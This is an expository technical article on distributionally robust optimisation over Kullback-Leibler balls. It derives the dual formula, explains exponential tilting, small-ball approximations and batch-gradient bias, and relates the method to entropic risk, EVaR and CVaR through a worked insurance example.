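# Robust decisions under Kullback-Leibler uncertainty, and what makes their pessimism principled

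## Background: choosing when the probability model may be wrong

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of making decisions with a probability model that the decision maker does not fully trust. The decision maker takes a set of models that might be true, finds each option's highest average loss across the set, and picks the option for which this loss is smallest. One common version uses every model within a fixed Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the original, where KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Economists, control engineers, operations researchers and reinforcement learning researchers all use some form of the method, often under different names. It is pessimistic by construction, and much of the theory concerns whether that pessimism is well justified.

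### Expected loss and its weak point

The textbook way to decide under uncertainty is to minimise expected loss. Write x for the decision and L(x) for the loss it brings, which also depends on some outcome that nobody knows yet. Write P0 for the nominal model, the term that Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use for the best available guess at the distribution of outcomes. The decision maker then solves

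minimise over x: E_P0[L(x)],

where E_P0 is the average under P0. Problems of this form go by the name of stochastic programs, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace them to two independent papers of 1955, by Beale and by Dantzig.

For example, a risky option might lose 10 with nominal probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 1. Insurance removes the risk but costs 2. Someone who minimises expected loss would go uninsured, because 1 is less than 2.

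That choice depends on the loss probability of 0.1. Insurance breaks even at a probability of 0.2 and is the better buy above it. Suppose the 0.1 came from twenty past cases, two of which ended in a loss. Those cases don't reliably show that the true probability is below 0.2. If it were 0.25, going uninsured would be a mistake, costing 2.5 on average, yet a sample of twenty would still show two losses or fewer about 9% of the time.

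Choosing among options makes the problem worse, even when every estimate is right on average. Suppose two options both have a true expected loss of 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, independently of the other. Three times in four, at least one estimate is 0.5, and the decision maker picks an option with that estimate. The chosen option's estimate therefore averages 0.75, although its true expected loss is 1. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens generally. Anyone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the best-looking option should expect to be disappointed. Kuhn and colleagues note that other fields have found the same effect, which is called error maximisation in portfolio choice and overfitting in machine learning.

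### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Sampling error is only one reason to distrust P0. The economists Hansen and Sargent, who brought robust control into macroeconomics, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in their book chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*. Risk means unknown outcomes with known probabilities. Ambiguity is doubt about which of several models is right, and so about how much weight each deserves. Misspecification is doubt that any of them is right.

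All three can arise in the insurance example. If everyone agrees that the loss probability is 0.1, there is only risk. If one engineer says 0.1 and another says 0.3, and one of them must be right, there is ambiguity as well. If both engineers assumed that the equipment fails at a constant rate, but it ages, both models are misspecified and no weighting of them gives the truth.

Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes ambiguity from misspecification by what the decision maker expects from further evidence. Under ambiguity, she expects that enough evidence would lead her to one of the models on her list. Under misspecification, she takes the list seriously enough to use it but allows that her beliefs might never settle on any model in it.

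How can anyone guard against errors that they cannot describe in advance? Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, answer with two sorts of model. Structured models have a scientific or substantive motivation, like the climate models that a policy maker consults. Unstructured models have none. They are distributions that lie near the structured ones, and their job is to show what would happen if the structured models were somewhat off. A KL set around a single P0 consists almost entirely of unstructured models, which is why it suits misspecification better than a quarrel between named rivals. For the two engineers a decision maker could simply use the set {0.1, 0.3}. (With only two outcomes the distinction is hard to see, because every alternative distribution is just another loss probability. It matters once outcomes are richer.)

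KL divergence can also enter at more than one level. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, a 2023 article with nearly the same content as the chapter, Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about the weights on the models from doubt about the outcome probabilities inside each model. If the decision maker gives each engineer a weight of one half, doubt about the weights can raise the loss probability to at most 0.3, the gloomier engineer's figure, while doubt about the outcome probabilities can raise it further. The same mathematics applies to both kinds of doubt, so it is worth checking in any application which one the author means.

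### The worst case over a set of models

The ambiguity set is the set of distributions against which the decision maker wants protection. Writing Q for an alternative to P0, the DRO problem is

minimise over x: the maximum, over all Q in the ambiguity set, of E_Q[L(x)].

The inner maximisation finds the model Q under which a given decision x does worst, and different decisions can have different worst models. Kuhn and colleagues call it "nature's subproblem", as if an opponent picked Q after seeing x, but no such opponent need exist.

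In the example, insurance costs 2 under every Q, while the risky option costs 10q in expectation, where q is the loss probability under Q. The robust decision maker considers only the largest q in the set and insures if it exceeds 0.2.

The decision therefore depends largely on the size of the set. As Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022) point out in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a set that contains only one distribution gives ordinary expected-loss minimisation, while a set that contains every distribution over the possible outcomes gives classical robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome. In the second case, the risky option counts as a loss of 10, so the decision maker would pay up to 10 for insurance, however good the evidence that losses are rare. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model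 Misspecification*, warn more generally that if we allow too many ways for a model to be wrong, we can say little of value about the decision.

Choosing a set of distributions does not commit a decision maker to pessimism, so considering only the worst expected loss needs its own justification. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe an optimistic rule, which uses the best distribution in the set, and a compromise due to Hurwicz, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected losses. Suppose the set contains every q from 0.02 to 0.3. The risky option's expected loss is then 3 at worst and 0.2 at best. Equal weights give 1.6, so a decision maker who follows the compromise declines the insurance they would buy under the worst-case rule.

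### KL divergence, by hand

For distributions over a list of outcomes, with probabilities q_i under Q and p_i under P0, the KL divergence is

KL(Q||P0) = sum over i of q_i × log(q_i / p_i).

The logarithm is natural. For continuous outcomes, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Many authors call it relative entropy.

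Take the model that puts the loss probability at 0.2, where insurance breaks even. The loss outcome contributes 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) = 0.139. The no-loss outcome contributes 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) = −0.094. The sum is 0.044. Swapping the two arguments gives 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) = 0.037, which is close to 0.044 but not equal to it. Other loss probabilities give these values:

| Loss probability under Q | Expected loss of the risky option | Divergence with P0 as second argument | Divergence with P0 as first argument |
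|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.105 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.303 | infinite |

Kullback and Leibler introduced the measure for discriminating between statistical populations, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, and a value like 0.044 can be read in those terms. If Q is true, each new observation raises the log-likelihood ratio of Q over P0 by KL(Q||P0) on average. At 0.044 per observation, the expected log ratio takes 67 or 68 observations to reach the equivalent of 20 to 1, so someone with twenty records has only weak grounds for ruling Q out. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) also interprets the measure in forecasting terms, as the expected log-loss from using one distribution to approximate another, and notes that its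 value stays the same when the analyst re-expresses the outcomes on another scale, such as logarithms of money.

The KL ball of radius ρ is the set of all Q with KL(Q||P0) at most ρ. Hu and Hong call ρ the "index of ambiguity". In the insurance example, the table shows that the robust decision maker insures only when the radius exceeds 0.044. Below that, no model in the ball has a loss probability as high as 0.2, so she goes uninsured like everyone else.

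The lack of symmetry matters much more than the gap between 0.044 and 0.037 suggests. KL(Q||P0) averages over outcomes using Q's probabilities. If Q gives any probability to an outcome that P0 rules out, the divergence is infinite, and Q lies outside the ball at every radius. Suppose a flood could cost 100 and P0 gives it probability zero. If Q gives the flood a probability of 0.001 and scales down all other probabilities proportionally, KL(Q||P0) is infinite, but KL(P0||Q) is only 0.001. The reverse happens if Q instead gives the loss of 10 probability zero. KL(Q||P0) is then 0.105, while KL(P0||Q) is infinite.

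The reverse KL ball is a different set, containing all Q with KL(P0||Q) at most ρ. Its members may add outcomes that P0 leaves out, but they must keep every outcome that P0 allows. Kuhn and colleagues call it the likelihood ambiguity set and report that it has statistical guarantees of its own. Authors sometimes use "KL ambiguity set" for either ball, so readers must check which argument of the divergence is the nominal model.

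A penalty can take the place of the hard boundary. The penalty objective is the maximum over all Q of

E_Q[L] − λ × KL(Q||P0),

where λ is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from P0. With λ = 10, the model with loss probability 0.2 scores 2 − 0.44 = 1.56. The model with loss probability 0.3 scores 3 − 1.54 = 1.46, which is lower even though its mean loss is higher, because it is less plausible by the lights of P0. A very large λ brings back the nominal expected loss, and a small one lets distant and damaging models count almost in full. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues read λ as an index of the fear of misspecification, with lower values meaning more fear.

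### Where the method came from

Surveys usually start with Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock before seeing demand and knows only its mean and variance. Scarf looked for the order quantity that maximises expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance.

Control engineers also studied this problem, because they wanted controllers that keep working when the model of the system is inaccurate. According to Hansen and Sargent, the relative-entropy version grew out of work by Jacobson (1973), Whittle (1981) and Petersen and co-authors (2000), who found it too simple to assume independent, normally distributed shocks with mean zero. Hansen and Sargent then adapted these methods to dynamic economic models.

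Operations researchers long used sets like Scarf's, which fix a few moments of the distribution. Rahimian and Mehrotra trace the dominance of the name DRO to one paper of this kind, by Delage and Ye in 2010. But very different distributions can share the same few moments. The risky option in the example has mean 1 and variance 9, and so does a bell curve centred on 1 with standard deviation 3, under which the option would bring a gain more than a third of the time. A set that fixes only the mean and variance also doesn't shrink to a single distribution as data accumulate, however precisely the data determine those two numbers. In response, as Kuhn and colleagues describe, researchers began to build the set as a neighbourhood of a reference distribution, typically the observed frequencies, and to shrink its radius as the sample grows. This approach began with Ben-Tal and co-authors in 2013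 and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016.

KL was an early choice for such neighbourhoods, largely because it keeps the problem easy to solve. Hu and Hong showed that the robust problem is often no harder than the original stochastic program, for both discrete and continuous outcomes. The main alternative is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move between outcomes and how far, and so allows distributions that put probability on outcomes P0 rules out. Both are still standard in late 2026. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats Wasserstein sets and the family of divergences that includes KL as the canonical examples. *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge* (2026) acknowledges that KL makes the inner maximisation tractable, but criticises its abstract interpretation and its requirement that Q put no probability on outcomes P0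 rules out.

### Three defences of pessimism

Pessimism here means judging an option by less than its estimated expected value (or by more than its estimated expected loss) because the estimate or the model may be wrong. Its defenders argue for it in three different ways. Decision theorists defend it as a preference, arguing that a person whose choices obey certain reasonable-looking axioms will behave as if she feared the worst nearby model. Statisticians and operations researchers defend it as a guarantee that, with a suitable set of models, the true expected loss of the chosen decision will rarely exceed the loss predicted from the data. When the true expected loss does exceed the prediction, this is called out-of-sample disappointment. In offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must learn a policy for sequential decisions from a fixed dataset, researchers defend pessimism as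 caution, arguing that the algorithm should mark down actions that the data barely cover because it can't try them out.

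## The worst case inside a KL ball

In the insurance example it is easy to find the worst model in a KL ball, because a model there is a single number, the loss probability. Most problems are harder. With a thousand possible outcomes a model is a list of a thousand probabilities, and with continuous outcomes it is a whole density curve. Hu and Hong showed that the search over all of these models reduces to a search over one number, λ. For a ball of radius ρ around P0,

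maximum of E_Q[L] over the ball = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P0[exp(L/λ)] }.

The right-hand side involves only the nominal model. As in the penalty objective, λ penalises moving away from P0, but here the minimisation determines its value instead of the decision maker.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts by describing Q as a reweighting of P0. Let W be the likelihood ratio Q/P0, outcome by outcome. For the model with loss probability 0.2, W is 0.2/0.1 = 2 at the loss and 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 at no loss. An average under Q is then a weighted average under P0, a step that statisticians call a change of measure:

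E_Q[L] = E_P0[W L] and KL(Q||P0) = E_P0[W log W].

Any non-negative W that averages 1 under P0 corresponds to some Q, so we can find the worst case by choosing W to maximize E_P0[W L] while keeping E_P0[W log W] at or below ρ. The objective is linear in W and the constraint is convex, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

Next, a charge replaces the hard limit. The Lagrangian is

E_P0[W L] − λ × (E_P0[W log W] − ρ).

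For a fixed λ, the term λρ is constant, so the same W maximises both the Lagrangian and the penalty objective.

This maximisation has an explicit solution. The requirement that W average 1 needs a multiplier of its own, μ. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero at each outcome gives

L − λ(log W + 1) + μ = 0,

so log W equals L/λ plus a constant. The constant that makes W average 1 gives

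W* = exp(L/λ) / E_P0[exp(L/λ)].

This is exponential tilting. It multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, and more steeply when λ is small. Substituting W* into the Lagrangian cancels the terms in L and leaves λ log E_P0[exp(L/λ)] + λρ, where the first term is the entropic risk measure.

So far each λ gives only an upper bound. Every Q in the ball has a divergence of at most ρ, so the charge on it is zero or negative, and the Lagrangian is at least E_Q[L]. The maximum of the Lagrangian over all W is therefore at least the worst expected loss in the ball. Strong duality is the stronger result that the smallest of these bounds is exact. To see why, write Q_λ for the tilted distribution and differentiate the bound with respect to λ. The slope is

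ρ − KL(Q_λ||P0).

At an interior minimum the slope is zero, so Q_λ lies exactly on the boundary of the ball. The charge is zero there, so the bound equals the expected loss under Q_λ. Since Q_λ belongs to the ball, no smaller bound is possible.

Hu and Hong need to assume only that the loss has a light right tail, meaning that E_P0[exp(sL)] is finite for some s > 0. Bounded and normally distributed losses satisfy this assumption. When it fails, the worst expected loss is infinite at every positive radius.

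### The identity behind the formula

The solution of the penalty problem is much older than DRO. It is a case of the identity

log E_P0[exp(f)] = maximum over Q of { E_Q[f] − KL(Q||P0) },

with f = L/λ and both sides multiplied by λ. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) calls it the Donsker-Varadhan formula, after a paper of 1975. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, call it the Gibbs variational principle and trace it to Gibbs's work of 1902.

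*Partitioning a macroscopic system into independent subsystems* (2017) describes the identity as a generalisation of the thermodynamic relation F = E − TS, in which free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. Here λ corresponds to temperature, and loss corresponds to energy with its sign reversed. As a system cools, it goes from spreading over its states to concentrating in those with the lowest energy. Similarly, the tilted distribution concentrates on the worst outcomes when λ is low.

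A short proof also shows how much any other choice of Q falls short. For every Q with finite divergence from P0,

E_Q[L] − λ KL(Q||P0) = λ log E_P0[exp(L/λ)] − λ KL(Q||Q_λ).

This equation follows from splitting log(Q/P0) into log(Q/Q_λ) plus log(Q_λ/P0), where the second part is L/λ − log E_P0[exp(L/λ)]. The equation's last term is zero at Q = Q_λ and lowers the total everywhere else, so the left side is largest at Q_λ. With λ = 10 in the insurance example, the tilted loss probability is 0.232 and the maximum is 1.59. The models with loss probabilities 0.2 and 0.3 gave 1.56 and 1.46 in the background section, both slightly lower.

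According to Hu and Hong, earlier authors, including Hansen and Sargent, found the tilted solution heuristically and then verified it with Jensen's inequality. Hu and Hong's derivation is longer, but it also covers the case where the best λ is zero, which matters for large balls.

### The insurance example at radius 0.1

For the risky option, E_P0[exp(L/λ)] is 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(10/λ). At ρ = 0.1 the quantity to minimise is

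0.1λ + λ log(0.9 + 0.1 × exp(10/λ)).

Any λ gives an upper bound on the expected loss of going uninsured. The bound is 2.97 at λ = 5 and 2.86 at λ = 15, and its minimum is 2.57, at λ = 8.81.

Tilting P0 gives the worst model. At λ = 8.81, the factor exp(10/λ) is 3.11, so the loss outcome has weight 0.311 against 0.9 for no loss. Dividing by the total of 1.211 gives a loss probability of 0.257. The model's divergence from P0 is 0.257 × log(2.57) + 0.743 × log(0.743/0.9), or 0.100, so it lies on the boundary of the ball, as it should. Insurance costs 2, less than the worst expected loss of 2.57, so the robust decision maker now buys it.

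The table repeats the calculation for other radii. Its last two columns contain approximations that come up below.

| Radius ρ | Best λ | Worst loss probability | Worst expected loss | Variance approximation | With skewness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.7 | 0.145 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 8.81 | 0.257 | 2.57 | 2.34 | 2.61 |
| 0.5 | 4.59 | 0.495 | 4.95 | 4.00 | 5.33 |
| 1 | 3.34 | 0.689 | 6.89 | 5.24 | 7.91 |
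| 2 | 1.94 | 0.951 | 9.51 | 7.00 | 12.33 |
| 2.303 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 7.44 | 13.58 |

In the last row, the worst model makes the loss certain. A model that puts all its probability on an outcome with nominal probability κ has divergence −log κ from P0, which here is −log 0.1 = 2.303. At that radius or above, the ball contains the model in which the equipment always fails, so the worst expected loss is the maximum loss of 10. Hu and Hong proved that, in general, the best λ is zero exactly when the loss has a largest value, P0 gives that value a positive probability κ, and ρ is at least −log κ.

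In *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications*, Kocuk (2020) derives a related limit. If P0 has finitely many outcomes, the divergence from P0 of any distribution on them is at most log(1/p), where p is the smallest nominal probability. A ball of that radius contains every distribution on the outcomes, so enlarging it has no effect. For n distinct records with equal weight, the limit is log n, about 3.0 for twenty records and 6.9 for a thousand. In his experiments, Kocuk sets the radius at 0 to 25% of this limit. The radius of 0.1 in the insurance example is a little over 4% of its limit.

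### Minimising a probability of failure

Hu and Hong consider the case where all that matters is whether a design fails, so the loss is 1 for failure and 0 for success. For a given radius, the worst-case failure probability in the ball depends only on the design's nominal failure probability, and never falls as that probability rises. The design with the lowest nominal failure probability therefore also has the lowest worst-case failure probability at every radius, though all the designs tie if the ball is large enough to make failure certain for each of them in the worst case. The insurance decision could change because its options had losses of different sizes.

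The ball does matter when the decision maker has to meet a fixed standard. Hu and Hong calculate that, to keep the failure probability at or below 5% under every model in the ball, the nominal failure probability must be at most 2.5% at radius 0.01, 0.27% at radius 0.1, and about four in a hundred billion at radius 1. Few nominal models are accurate enough in their tails to justify the last figure, so a radius that looks moderate for an average loss can be far too large for a safety standard.

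### Normally distributed losses

When L is normal under P0, with mean m and standard deviation σ, calculus gives the whole answer. The entropic term λ log E_P0[exp(L/λ)] equals m + σ²/(2λ), so the problem is to minimise λρ + m + σ²/(2λ). The best λ is σ/√(2ρ), and the worst expected loss is

m + σ√(2ρ).

Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean by σ²/λ, which equals σ√(2ρ) for a ball of radius ρ, and leaves its variance unchanged. The worst model is the same bell curve moved towards higher losses. A radius of 0.5 moves it by one standard deviation, and a radius of 2 moves it by two standard deviations.

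The variance stays the same because changing it would use up divergence without raising the average loss. Hu and Hong confirm this by solving the problem again with only normal distributions allowed as alternatives, and get the same answer. They also extend the result to a loss that is a weighted sum of jointly normal quantities, as in a portfolio. The robust investor then minimises the mean loss plus √(2ρ) standard deviations of the portfolio's loss. This is a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem that solvers handle easily.

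If the loss is proportional to a count that follows a Poisson distribution under P0, the worst model is also Poisson, with a higher mean. At ρ = 0.1, a nominal mean of 5 rises to about 6.03. Hu and Hong show that, for linear losses, the worst model stays in the same family across the exponential families, a large class that includes the normal, Poisson and gamma distributions. An analyst can therefore often report the worst case as a changed parameter, which is easier to discuss with an expert than a list of weights.

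### Small balls and variance

For other losses, a similar formula holds approximately when the ball is small. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives it from the tilted solution. Write β for 1/λ and ψ(β) for log E_P0[exp(βL)]. The worst expected loss is ψ′(β), and the condition that the worst model lies on the boundary is

βψ′(β) − ψ(β) = ρ.

A small ball means a small β, so both functions can be expanded around zero. Let v be the variance of L under P0. To leading order ψ(β) is mβ + vβ²/2, which turns the boundary condition into vβ²/2 = ρ, or β = √(2ρ/v). The expected loss ψ′(β) is m + vβ to the same order, and substituting for β gives

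worst expected loss ≈ m + √(2ρv).

In the insurance example m is 1 and v is 9, so at ρ = 0.1 the approximation is 1 + √1.8 = 2.34, while the exact value is 2.57. The approximation gives every loss the worst expected value of a normal loss with the same mean and variance, so it misses the skewness of a loss that is usually zero and occasionally large.

Lam also gives the next term, κ₃ρ/(3v), where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation of the loss from its mean. For the risky option κ₃ is 72, and the extra term raises the estimate to 2.61, much closer to the exact value of 2.57. But neither version is reliable at large radii. At ρ = 2 the corrected approximation is 12.33, although the loss can't exceed 10. Even in small balls the error can change the decision. Insurance is the better choice above a radius of 0.044 under the exact calculation, but only above 0.056 under the simple approximation.

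Because of the square root, even a small radius can raise the worst expected loss substantially. Moving from complete trust in P0 to a radius of 0.01 raises it by 0.45, or 45%, and the radius must roughly quadruple to double that increase. With a penalty instead of a radius, the expected loss under the tilted distribution rises in proportion to the ambiguity parameter, which here is 1/λ (*Worst-case sensitivity*, 2020). For large λ, this expected loss is approximately m + v/λ. Two studies' estimates of sensitivity to "ambiguity" are therefore comparable only if both measure ambiguity in the same way.

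The approximation is most useful where the exact problem is hard. Lam mainly studies losses that depend on a long sequence of independent draws from the same distribution, such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue. If the alternative model must also keep the draws independent and identically distributed, the problem is no longer convex, and tilting the whole sequence at once does not solve it. Lam derives an expansion of the same form for this case, whose coefficients the analyst can estimate by simulating the nominal model.

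*Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) uses the variance formula to simplify a reinforcement learning algorithm. The exact method would solve a worst-case problem at every update. The paper replaces that worst case with the nominal mean minus √(2ρ × variance), with a minus sign because the quantity is a reward. The approximation is accurate to order ρ, so it suits only small balls.

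### Choosing the decision and λ together

Everything so far took the decision as fixed. For the full problem, write L(x) for the loss from decision x. The robust decision maker solves

minimise over x and λ ≥ 0: λρ + λ log E_P0[exp(L(x)/λ)].

This is a single minimisation, with just one more variable than the nominal problem.

The objective is also jointly convex in x and λ if the loss is convex in x for every outcome. For any fixed weights W, the Lagrangian is convex in x and linear in λ. The objective is the maximum of these functions over all W, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Every local minimum is therefore global, and a solver can optimize x and λ together. With a non-convex loss, as in training a neural network, the formula still holds for each x, but local minima may not be global.

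If the expectation has no closed form, the analyst can draw N outcomes from P0 and replace it with a sample average:

minimise over x and λ ≥ 0: λρ + λ log( (1/N) × sum over j of exp(L_j(x)/λ) ),

where L_j(x) is the loss in the j-th draw. Hu and Hong show that the solutions converge to the true ones as N grows. Convergence can be slow when λ is small, since a handful of the largest losses then dominate the average.

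A conic solver can solve the problem when the number of outcomes is moderate. Kocuk observes that the KL constraint can be written using the exponential cone, the set of triples (a, b, c) with b > 0 and a ≥ b × exp(c/b), together with its limit points. Outcome i contributes q_i log(q_i/p_i) to the divergence. This contribution is at most d_i exactly when the triple (p_i, q_i, −d_i) lies in the cone, and the ball requires the d_i to sum to at most ρ. Taking the dual of the inner maximisation gives a single problem that the commercial solver MOSEK accepts directly. The method also allows whole-number decisions, such as which warehouses to open, and Kocuk applies it to stock ordering and facility location. The problem needs one cone constraint for each outcome, so it grows with the data.

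### Large datasets and biased gradients

A machine learning dataset may have millions of records, and computing even one exact gradient then takes a lot of computation. Ordinary training instead computes the gradient on a small random batch, which equals the exact gradient on average. For the KL objective, the batch gradient is biased because of how the records are weighted. The exact gradient weights each record by exp(L_i/λ) divided by the sum of these terms over the whole dataset, but a batch method divides by the sum over the batch, which varies from batch to batch.

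The logarithm biases the batch version of the objective downward, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). In the insurance example with λ = 8.81, the true entropic term is 1.69, but its average over random batches of ten records is 1.57, partly because 35% of such batches contain no loss. Batches of a hundred shrink the gap from 0.11 to about 0.01. At λ = 2, batches of ten average 4.00 when the true value is 5.51. The bias is thus largest for the most cautious decision makers, and it makes their objective less cautious than they intended.

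Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bounded this bias for two related objectives, the average of the worst fraction of losses and the worst case over a chi-square ball. In their image-classification experiments, the bias was negligible even with batches of ten. They also built an estimator that removes almost all the bias by combining batches of different sizes, but its extra variance made it worse in practice than plain batches. Those experiments did not use KL balls, where the exponential weights can be far more uneven.

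*Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for the KL ball itself. It treats the objective as a function of an average, and updates estimates of that average and its gradient from one step to the next instead of starting over with each batch. The batch size can then stay constant, and the computation per step does not depend on the number of records. For convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations needed to get within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε². This matches the best earlier methods, which had to store and update a separate weight for every record. The algorithm adjusts λ along with the decision, so the user sets only the radius. The guarantees assume bounded losses and a small positive lower bound on λ.

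Another way out is to change the divergence. Gladin and colleagues replace KL with a "Safe KL" divergence that does not allow any outcome's probability to grow by more than a factor of 1/c, for a small number c that the user picks. Up to a constant, the penalty objective becomes

minimise over x and a: the average over records of { a + (λ/c) × log(1 + c × exp((L(x) − a)/λ)) }.

The average is now outside the logarithm, so a batch gives an unbiased gradient. The new objective never exceeds the KL one (once the constant is restored), and the gap shrinks with c. The change also helps avoid numerical overflow. With λ = 0.01, exp(L/λ) exceeds the largest double-precision number once the loss passes about 7.1. Methods that drop the logarithm and minimise the raw exponentials overflow unless they take very small steps.

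Gladin and colleagues tested the method on a linear model of Californian house prices, using 20,640 records and a KL penalty. With batches of a thousand, the ordinary batch gradient and the new one worked about equally well. With batches of ten or a hundred, the new gradient usually reached a lower objective, although all the settings performed similarly at the smallest λ, 0.2. Setting c to 0.001 gave the best results, while 0.1 left a visible approximation gap and 0.00001 slowed the optimisation. The user therefore still has to tune c, and the ambiguity is not quite the KL kind any more.

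## The entropic risk measure and the KL ball compared

The formula for the worst case in a KL ball contains the entropic risk measure,

λ log E_P0[exp(L/λ)],

so it is tempting to treat optimising over a KL ball and minimising entropic risk as the same method. They can lead to opposite decisions. Someone who uses the entropic risk measure picks λ once and applies it to every option. Someone who uses a ball picks ρ once, and the minimisation then finds a different λ for each option.

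The worst expected loss over the ball is a risk measure in its own right. Ahmadi-Javid, in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, gave it that name, or EVaR for short. Authors usually state EVaR at a level α instead of a radius, where α = exp(−ρ), or equivalently ρ = log(1/α). (Finance papers often write γ for 1/λ and work with gains instead of losses, which reverses some signs.)

### Fixing λ or fixing ρ

Suppose Anna fixes the radius at 0.1 and Ben fixes λ at 8.81, the best λ for going uninsured at that radius. They then get the same worst model for going uninsured, with a loss probability of 0.257 and an expected loss of 2.57. Anna buys insurance because its price, 2, is less than 2.57. Ben first subtracts the penalty for moving away from P0, which is 8.81 × 0.1 = 0.88. This leaves an entropic risk of 1.69, which is below the price, so he declines.

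This is consistent with duality, because 8.81 is the best λ for an option that Anna rejects. Insurance costs 2 under every model, so its best λ is zero, and Ben would buy it too if his λ were below about 6.6. A fixed λ reproduces the ball's decision when it is the best λ for the option that the ball selects, but nobody knows that value before solving the ball problem.

*Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (Melo, 2026), a study of how people decide what to pay attention to, calls this λ the shadow price of the radius. It also warns against a related mistake, which is to treat the ball formula with ρ set to zero as the entropic risk measure. That formula gives the ordinary expected loss, because it still minimises over λ, and without the λρ term the lowest value comes from letting λ grow without limit.

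The link between the two measures is still useful for computation. For sequential decisions, *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) swaps the order of the two optimisations by first finding the plan with the best entropic risk for each λ, then adding λρ and choosing λ. In the insurance example, λ = 8.81 gives 1.69 + 0.88 = 2.57, while λ near zero gives 2, so the procedure correctly selects insurance.

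Anna and Ben also choose differently if they can insure any fraction of the loss. Keeping a unit of risk costs Anna 2.57 in the worst case, while insuring it costs 2, so she insures all of it. Ben insures 29% and keeps the rest. He would keep some risk at any positive λ, because the first small fraction he keeps adds almost no variance. It therefore costs him only its nominal expected loss, about 1 per unit, which is less than the price of insurance.

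*Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) finds the same pattern in investment. An investor with a small enough radius holds the same portfolio as an investor with the matching λ. With a larger radius, the investor stays out of the market, whereas an investor with a fixed λ always takes some risky position. In Anna's case, full cover is the best choice at any price from about 0.01 to 2.57. If she bought more than full cover, she would profit from a loss, and her worst model would be one in which losses almost never happen.

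### Entropic risk as a series

For large λ we can expand the entropic risk in the cumulants of L, which begin with the mean m, the variance v and the average cubed deviation κ₃:

λ log E_P0[exp(L/λ)] = m + v/(2λ) + κ₃/(6λ²) + ...

For the risky option at λ = 8.81, the mean is 1, the variance term adds 0.51 and the skewness term adds 0.15. These total 1.67, close to the exact 1.69. Tilting raises the expected loss by v/λ, but the variance term is only half of that because the penalty for moving away from P0 subtracts the other half.

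Entropic risk falls towards the nominal expected loss (here 1) as λ grows, and rises towards the largest possible loss (here 10) as λ shrinks to zero.

Entropic risk also has an older interpretation as a certainty equivalent. A sure loss of 1.69 gives the same average of exp(L/8.81) as the risky option, so Ben's choices match those of someone who trusts P0 completely but has exponential utility. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, credit de Finetti with the converse. If a risk measure never falls when losses rise, rises by exactly the amount of any sure loss added, and is the certainty equivalent of some continuous, increasing utility function, it must be an entropic risk measure or the plain expected loss.

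### EVaR, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

EVaR takes its name from value-at-risk (VaR), a standard measure in banking. VaR at level α is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. A "95% VaR" is the VaR at α = 0.05.

The Chernoff bound connects the two. For any λ > 0 and any threshold t,

P0(L ≥ t) ≤ E_P0[exp(L/λ)] × exp(−t/λ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t gives

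t = λ log E_P0[exp(L/λ)] + λ log(1/α).

The loss reaches this t with probability at most α, so t is at least as large as the VaR. Since log(1/α) = ρ, t is the quantity that the ball formula minimises over λ. Every λ gives an upper bound on the VaR, and EVaR is the smallest of these bounds.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes, lies between the two. It too is a worst case over a set of models, namely those that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. For such a model log(Q/P0) never exceeds log(1/α), so its average under Q, the KL divergence, can't exceed that either. The ball of radius log(1/α) therefore contains the whole CVaR set, and

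VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR.

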